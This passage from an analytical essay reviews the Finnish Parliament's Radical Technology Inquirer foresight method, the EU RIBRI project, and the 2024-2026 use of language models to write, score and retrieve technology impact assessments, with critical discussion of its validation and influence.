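In 2016 the European Commission invited tenders for a version of RTI covering the whole of Europe. The project, the Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer (RIBRI), began in summer 2017 and started from the 2013 method because the 2018 version was not yet available. Accounts of its leadership differ. *The Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer*, from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, names FFRC as leader of the consortium, while the trade fair Hannover Messe says the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI directed the work. The third partner was Institutul de Prospectivă in Romania. The final report, *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future* (Warnke, Cuhls and colleagues, 2019), lists the Fraunhofer researchers first and includes Marjukka Parkkinen and Kuusi from Turku.

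The partners kept the idea of comparing technologies with future value networks but changed most of the rest. They revised the networks after interviews with 35 experts from 22 European countries. According to Fraunhofer ISI's *RIBRI*, a language-analysis program went through about 500,000 news items and picked out topics that appeared for the first time. People then refined the list and assessed the entries.

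| | RTI, 2018 | RIBRI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 1,600 links from a Facebook group | About 500,000 news items, scanned by a program |
| Entries | 100 technologies | 87 technologies and 13 social innovations |
| Who judged | Linturi and Kuusi, after expert workshops | Experts consulted online and a panel of PhD students |
| Maturity | Seven levels, based on technical and market progress | Five levels, based on patents and publications |
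| Result | One ranking | Separate ratings for maturity, likely use by 2038 and Europe's position |

Keeping the ratings separate avoids the problem of multiplying impact by maturity, and wider consultation reduces the influence of any two people. The European method also has weaknesses. Warnke and colleagues thank the PhD students for completing their survey "under severe time pressure". Warnke's team also gave a low maturity rating to some well-established fields in which patents and publications had recently risen steeply, because they thought important new directions might emerge. This rule may explain why speech recognition is among their 45 fast-moving technologies of low maturity, although Linturi and Kuusi had placed it at level 6 out of 7.

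AI was the subject of the first policy recommendation, which urged the EU to position itself for a coming wave. Warnke and colleagues connected sixteen entries with it:

- software and interfaces: advanced deep learning, computational creativity, chatbots, swarm intelligence, and the recognition of speech, emotions and gestures
- hardware and brain research: neuromorphic chips (modelled on biological brains), computing memory, artificial synapses and the mapping of brain functions
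- applications: driverless vehicles, flying cars, humanoid robots, precision farming and automated indoor farming

Here too, the broad expectation has proved more accurate than the detail. Warnke and colleagues thought Europe held a leading position in chatbots and should exploit it. The most widely used chatbots today come from American and Chinese companies.

RIBRI provides some support for RTI's emphasis on AI, since it reached a similar conclusion from much more material and with many more judges. But it is not independent confirmation, because Kuusi helped write both reports and Vähämäki spoke at the European project's workshop on value networks.

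### From the rankings to Parliament

Maria Höyssä, a senior research fellow at FFRC, has been the Committee's senior adviser since 2017. Her post connected the centre more closely to the Committee's daily work than commissions or expert hearings could. She helped to draft Committee statements that refer to RTI, as did Vähämäki, the MP who presented the policy problems.

Three studies in 2020 and 2021 applied the 2018 framework to particular subjects. The first, on genetic engineering, began because the European Commission was asking member states about new genomic techniques. Finland's Board for Gene Technology, which coordinated the national survey, asked the Committee whether it had considered how the field had developed since 2018. The study updated the evidence on the relevant technologies. The Board's request is better evidence of demand for the Committee's work than the Committee's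 own references to it, but it does not show that the study changed Finland's reply.

The Committee also commissioned a study of pandemic technologies. The study used the twenty networks to examine how technology had limited the harm from COVID-19 and how the pandemic had affected the expected transformations. It also made recommendations for several networks.

The third study, *Towards a Better Future* (Linturi 2021), used a questionnaire to assess how each challenger regime would help or hinder each of the United Nations' sustainable development goals once that regime had become normal and well regulated. Assessing whole regimes makes sense because a technology's effect on sustainability depends on how people use it. But the study assumes that every challenger regime succeeds, so it cannot test whether the 2018 forecasts were right.

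Material from RTI entered a parliamentary text most directly in the 2018 round. Linturi and Kuusi listed legislative objectives and future professions under each of the twenty networks, and the Committee included both in its own statement, a formal document that other MPs and ministries could use.

The step from statement to law is much harder to trace. One of the draft objectives for energy, for example, was to let households trade electricity with one another. In December 2018 the EU adopted a renewable energy directive that required every member state to let households sell their surplus power, including through direct trade. Finland would have had to allow this even if RTI had never existed, so a change in Finnish law would not by itself show that the method had influenced it.

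Most of the documented influence is citation and discussion. Linturi and colleagues report that the City of Helsinki used the 2018 report in its long-term planning, that experts cited it in committee hearings, and that hundreds of articles, theses and studies, mainly Finnish, drew on it. The press was especially interested in the future professions. In 2016 Linturi wrote that some topics from the 2013 report had led to regulatory changes that opened new markets, but he did not name the regulations. He also asked six organisations, including Sitra and VTT, about a shared database of technologies and Finnish expertise. All six were interested, and most thought funding it was possible, but several warned against creating another separate system.

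Nearly all of this evidence comes from people involved in the work. Four of them wrote the 2022 article. Linturi and Kuusi designed the method, Vähämäki led the section that ordered it, and Höyssä advises the Committee. They disclose these roles and the Committee's funding, and state that the funding did not influence the data or the analysis and that they wrote the article after the funded projects had ended. The disclosure helps readers judge the claims, but it does not replace an outside evaluation. Arter's survey of Committee members is independent, but it dates from 2000, so it cannot show whether RTI later improved the Committee's low standing.

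A changed law or budget would be stronger evidence, but Linturi and colleagues identify neither. Vähämäki also sat on the Finance Committee, which examines the state budget, so RTI had at least one potential route to public money.

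## Technology assessment with generative AI, 2024–2026

In 2022, Linturi and colleagues ruled out AI for RTI's scoring because they doubted its imagination and its grasp of social needs. Two of the four, Linturi and Höyssä, later joined a pilot project, begun in 2024, in which a language model did the scoring. The earlier refusal was not due to unfamiliarity, since the Committee had already experimented with AI that writes text and holds conversations, and Linturi (2021) had reported to it on the state of the technology in *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan kokeilu*.

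The reasons for the change were mostly practical. In the pilot report, *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025) write that RTI's main weakness was that identifying impacts took a great deal of labour and depended heavily on particular people. The Committee hoped to transfer Linturi's expertise to a research institution and invited proposals. FFRC and the University of Turku's Disruption Lab responded together with Linturi. This gave FFRC a direct part in producing RTI, beyond Höyssä's advisory post. The transfer was only partial, however, because Linturi supervised the pilot and wrote the description of the technology that the AI relied on.

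### The humanoid robot pilot

The team tested AI on a single technology, humanoid robots. These two-legged machines have hands and can work in spaces and with tools made for people. A tentative RTI scoring had suggested that they were maturing fast and would have large effects. EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight* adds that a robot could upload a newly learned skill to every other robot in its network, which is a reason to expect rapid spread.

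Two researchers gathered the facts by hand in autumn 2024. They covered eleven robots, of which five were American, four Chinese, one Canadian and one Norwegian-American, and had to update their findings in March 2025 because the companies had made further progress. They did not use AI for this step because they wanted to understand the field themselves first, and because they would have had to check the facts just as thoroughly if a model had collected them.

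Most of the robots could work for two to eight hours on a charge and carry between 5 and 20 kilograms. The hands accounted for about half of a robot's mechanical complexity. The team rated humanoid robots at maturity level 5, up from level 3 in 2018. This was cautious, because the first models were already on sale and level 6 on the pilot's scale requires only that products are reaching customers. In RTI's formula, the move from 3 to 5 would raise a technology's total value by two thirds even with no change in its expected impact.

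| Step | 2018 round | Pilot, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Facebook group | Two researchers |
| Describing the technology | Linturi and Kuusi | Linturi |
| Describing the twenty networks | Linturi and Kuusi | 2018 texts, revised with AI |
| Writing impact statements | Linturi and Kuusi | GPT o1 (two rounds), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (one round) |
| Scoring | Linturi and Kuusi | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
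| Review | 88 experts in 12 workshops | The five-person team |

For the impact statements, the team gave the model a description of the robots and a description of one value-producing network, and asked it to contrast the two and map the possible effects. They called this "intelligent creative tension". A model that has to connect a robot with each goal of, say, the food system will come up with less obvious answers than it would to an open question, which tends to produce the most likely and best-known ones. The team found that the prompts worked better once the network descriptions separated goals from values. They also cleared the conversation history between rounds so that earlier answers would not influence later ones.

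For the manufacture of goods, the models suggested mass unemployment among less-skilled workers, new social classes based on who owns robots, customised products without extensive retooling, and the production of illegal goods. For remote impact, the network for acting at a distance, they suggested robots as physical stand-ins for absent people, emotional attachment to robot avatars, anonymous crime, and a market for robot insurance. Some of the suggestions are specific to humanoid robots, while others, such as electronic waste from discarded machines, would apply to almost any device. The team left doubtful statements in the report so that readers could judge the AI's work.

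The early rounds focused on benefits and direct consequences, so the team wrote prompts that asked for harms and systemic risks, and designed the third round, with Claude, to find what the first two had missed. RTI counts harmful effects too, so a model that omits them will underrate a technology. The balance between good and bad effects in the final list reflects what the researchers asked for, and is little evidence of whether robots will do more good than harm.

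Claude then scored the impact on each network, using RTI's scale. It estimated the money and people affected for a country of about five million people, where €100 million a year comes to €20 per person, the 2018 threshold for 5 points. Björkroth and colleagues meant these figures only as rough indications of an effect's size. They concluded that humanoid robots would change all twenty networks significantly. They did not compare the robots' total score with those of other technologies, because nobody had scored any others in the same way.

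Without that comparison, the high scores are hard to interpret. They may mean that humanoid robots are exceptionally versatile, or that Claude gives high scores to any technology it is asked about. Claude had also written some of the statements it was scoring. In the report, Björkroth and colleagues mention a robot that dispenses medicines as an example of a machine with one use and no significant effect on society. That robot could have served as a simple control. If Claude had scored it by the same procedure and found large effects in all twenty networks, the team would have known that something was wrong.

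### The comparison with expert work

The pilot would be considered a success if AI produced analyses at least as good as the human analyses of 2018 with less labour. Björkroth and colleagues report that the models' work "not only matched but often exceeded the thoroughness" of the earlier expert workshops. Vähämäki, who chaired the Committee's steering group, wrote in the foreword that AI had cut the time needed to map the impacts to a fraction of what it had been.

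The saving in time is easy to believe, since a model can list dozens of possible applications in seconds. The claim about quality is weaker, because the pilot had only twenty pairs of technologies and networks to consider, while Linturi and Kuusi had 2,000 in 2018. A team that can give each pair a hundred times as much of its attention should produce a fuller list, with or without AI.

Thoroughness is also only part of quality, and a longer list may contain more guesses. The models' statements came from associations between two descriptions, whereas the weak signals of 2018 rested on tangible evidence. Björkroth and colleagues accept that in a full assessment researchers would have to remove the false positives before going further. Any estimate of the labour saved should account for the time this takes.

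The five researchers, including the method's main developer, judged the results themselves in team workshops. EPTA's description of the project sets a similar standard, under which the prompts should return results that an analyst who knows the source material finds credible and acceptable. This is a sensible way to catch nonsense, but it favours answers that match what the analyst already thinks. It also keeps some of the dependence on individuals that the project was supposed to reduce.

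No outside stakeholders reviewed the pilot. Björkroth and colleagues argue that such reviews seldom alter the overall picture, because RTI's scale is so coarse that only a large error would change a score. They add that stakeholders would probably notice an error of that size, but this is a reason to consult them, since the pilot had no outsiders to notice one.

The team describes its checking as rigorous, but it missed at least one well-known historical error in the 272-page report. To illustrate how unevenly motor vehicles spread, the report refers to Polish cavalry facing German tanks in the First World War. The story is set in 1939 and is largely a legend. The error has no bearing on robots, and a person, rather than AI, may well have written it.

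The policy proposals are a better guide to what Parliament gained or lost. The team chose the themes, Claude expanded them using the impact data, and the team checked and revised the drafts. The proposals cover education, social security, employment, internal security and the environment. They raise questions a labour ministry would recognise, such as how to pay for social insurance if fewer people earn wages, but the answers are vague. On income distribution, for example, policymakers may need to look for "mechanisms that ensure broad-based economic involvement and social stability". The 2018 legislative objectives, such as permitting wind power from kites, were specific enough for an MP to put to a minister or vote against.

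The pilot also leaves much of the 2022 objection unanswered. The models had to connect robots with goals and challenger regimes that Linturi and Kuusi had already defined. The 2018 descriptions told them what people need from transport or health care and gave a rival way of providing it, so the models did not have to work out either. They did their task well enough to be useful. But the finding that robots would strengthen remote work, the sharing economy and decentralised production arose partly because these regimes were in the texts the models received.

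Björkroth and colleagues chose the two models for their leading results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. MMLU does not test the ability to imagine effects that nobody has yet observed. The team wanted to show that adequate models existed, and expected newer ones to do better. Newer models have since replaced both, so the pilot's weaknesses in breadth or balance may no longer apply, but the weaknesses in how the team tested the results would remain with any model.

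### One hundred technologies again

In a foreword dated May 2025, Vähämäki proposed an AI-based update of the whole list during 2026. The project ran from 2025 to May 2026, and the Committee published the result as number 2/2026 in its series. The four Turku researchers from the pilot wrote it with Linturi. Kuusi, who had worked on both earlier full rounds, was not an author.

AI played a much larger part this time. Linturi and colleagues explain that chatbots had gained a "deep research" mode during the pilot, in which a model searches the web at length and reports its findings with references. This allowed a systematic scan for new technologies, and the team used generative AI in most of RTI's steps. The scan has a clear advantage over the Facebook group of 2018, whose chosen links came from a narrow circle of Finns, because a model can search in many languages and does not depend on what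 a few enthusiasts happen to read. However, the team had reasoned in the pilot that checking facts takes as much effort whoever collects them, and the new round had a hundred technologies to check.

The 2026 report sorts the hundred technologies into twelve groups and keeps the twenty value-producing networks. Björkroth and colleagues aimed to update the picture of technological change up to 2045 and to find out how far AI could support a full RTI assessment under strict rules. The 90-page summary covers both the networks and the technology groups, and readers can start with either. The evidence is in more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which include a table of impacts, the sources and maturity rating for each technology, the expected effects on each network and the scoring criteria.

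Höyssä used this material in a statement on the future of food, submitted to the Committee in June 2026. *Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) -tulosten tulkinta ravinnontuotannon ja ravitsemuksen tulevaisuudesta* (Höyssä 2026) picks out nine of the hundred technologies as the most important for a new food system. It describes first-, second- and third-order effects for each one, a more elaborate form than the short weak signals of 2018. The second-order effects often concern who would gain power or income.

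| Technology | Maturity (of 7) | Who would gain in the food system |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating AI agents | 6 | Those who control the coordinating software |
| Self-driving vehicles | 6 | Large fleet platforms and retailers |
| AI-driven scientific discovery | 5 | Owners of data, robotic laboratories and patents |
| Humanoid and general-purpose robots | 5 | Firms with task libraries and service capacity |
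| Cultured meat | 5 | Owners of growth media, bioreactors and patents |
| Synthetic biology | 5 | Owners of genetic designs and patents |
| Supply-chain tracing | 5 | Large buyers, and some trusted small producers |
| New gene editing | 5 | Patent holders and large agricultural firms |
| Gene drives against pests | 3 | Nobody in particular |

The maturity levels are plausible. Self-driving vehicles have risen one level since 2018, in line with the spread of driverless taxis, and humanoid robots remain at the level assigned in the pilot.

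Each effect is reasonable on its own, but they are less convincing as a set. In eight of the nine cases, the second-order effect is some version of the same idea, that value or bargaining power will move to whoever owns the platform, the data or the patents. Concentration of power is a real risk with many of these technologies, but a warning that applies to nearly all of them gives readers little help in judging where concentration is most likely or where competition law should act first. Part of the similarity may come from Höyssä's selection and editing. It may also come from the language models, which can produce the same plausible argument about almost any technology.

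Comparisons with 2018 have also become harder, because a change in a technology's score could now reflect either progress in the technology or the replacement of two human scorers by AI. Fixing this takes less work than it used to, since a model could score the 2018 evidence by the 2026 procedure, and several models could score all 2,000 pairs independently. AI could improve RTI's reliability more by checking the scores than by producing them faster.

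### A report for machines to read

Björkroth and colleagues designed the appendices mainly for AI systems. They gave the material a uniform structure, added a file that models can use to find each kind of information, and put the package on Parliament's website so that anyone can build a chatbot on it. Linturi made a public one, RTI-GPT, which works with a free ChatGPT account. Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the answers varies between models, even with identical data and instructions.

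An MP can now ask about a single committee matter and get an answer in minutes, which a 2,000-page report alone could not offer. The round also documents the reasons for its ratings at much greater length than its predecessors, which makes it more open in that respect. The risk is that one model writes a statement, another retrieves it, and an MP reads the summary without anybody having examined the original. One researcher could read all 2,000 pages in about a fortnight (67 hours at two minutes a page), but following up the sources would take far longer.

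Höyssä tried the chatbot on the same subject as the food statement and submitted the conversations as an annex, *Radical Technology Inquirerin (RTI-GPT:n) kanssa käydyt keskustelut ravitsemuksen ja ruoantuotannon tulevaisuudesta* (Höyssä, 2026). In the first prompt, Höyssä requested a memorandum in Finnish under five headings: method, expected change, key technologies, benefits and risks, and pace. Höyssä specified that the readers did not know RTI and told the chatbot to avoid the method's abbreviations. The purpose was to see how the result would differ from the statement Höyssä had compiled by hand.

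Höyssä found the two texts similar in content but different in style. Both put cultured meat first and synthetic biology second. The chatbot's memorandum highlighted six areas of technology, all of which were also in the handmade list, but it did not list self-driving vehicles, humanoid robots or gene drives separately, and it left out the maturity levels. It was more useful on the pace of change. The handmade statement expected moderate but accelerating change up to 2045, while the chatbot's version distinguished fast changes that do not affect eating habits, such as tracing and logistics, from slower ones, such as cultured meat and meals cooked by robots.

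This is good evidence that RTI-GPT can retrieve and condense its material, but it doesn't show that the material is correct, because Höyssä had compiled the handmade statement from the same appendices, using machine translation. A reader who doubts a sentence in the chatbot's answer also has a lot of searching to do, because the answer lists six files as sources and specifies a section for only one of them.

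The second prompt was more ambitious. Höyssä gave RTI-GPT the Government's report on food policy and asked whether it recognised the same transformation, what it had missed, and whether anything in it should change the chatbot's own memorandum. The answer was that the Government saw part of the change but treated it as a renewal of the existing food system. It listed seven gaps:

- who would capture the power and profit from new technology
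- synthetic biology and food from microbes
- gene editing
- personalised nutrition
- automated kitchens
- the effects on jobs and skills
- consumers' resistance to new foods

Some of these questions are useful for a committee to ask, especially those about jobs and ownership. But the comparison takes RTI's challenger regime as the standard. The chatbot had no means of telling whether a government that left out robot kitchens had overlooked them or had considered them and decided that farm incomes and fertiliser supplies matter more.

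The third part of the prompt partly corrected for this by directing the criticism at RTI as well. The 2026 results are a global overview for developed countries and contain nothing specific to Finland, which is odd in an assessment for the Finnish Parliament. The chatbot found the missing Finnish factors in the Government's report: a cold climate, long distances, dependence on sea transport, imports of farming and food inputs worth about €5.7 billion, and a self-sufficiency rate below 30% for protein feed. It concluded that new ways of making protein could reduce dependence on imports and create exports. This conclusion, which came from combining RTI with a document about Finland, is more practical for Finnish MPs than most of the seven gaps.

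### The 2026 results in committee

The Committee received the statement and its annex on Friday 12 June 2026. According to the minutes, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 28/2026 vp* (Parliament of Finland, Committee for the Future, 2026), the Committee closed its expert hearings on food policy and held a preparatory discussion the same morning. The meeting had eight agenda items and lasted 46 minutes, so the members can hardly have discussed the RTI material in detail there. The Committee's opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 1/2026 vp* (2026), went to the Agriculture and Forestry Committee. Two committees therefore had to accept any idea from RTI before it could affect Parliament's position on the food strategy.

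The minutes list Höyssä twice, as the Committee's permanent expert and as an FFRC researcher giving evidence. Höyssä also co-wrote the report on which that evidence relied. At another June meeting on food policy, Höyssä stood in as secretary for the Committee's counsel, Hietanen (Committee minutes, 2026). Hietanen had helped to settle the impact scores in 2013. These overlapping roles get research to MPs quickly, and the minutes disclose them. But they leave the Committee without anyone at its meetings whose job is to question RTI, now that AI has made RTI's results harder to check by reading them.

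The Committee also discussed AI in a larger report, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), its reply to the Government's scenarios for 2045. When the Committee presented the report in plenary, its fifth main message was about technological upheaval, especially AI. It said that AI could bring great opportunities but could also increase inequality, unsettle the labour market and help hostile actors to influence people, and that Finland urgently needed to prepare. Since 2018, RTI had forecast that AI would affect work and power structures, but by 2026 the Committee could have formed the same view from newspaper coverage alone.
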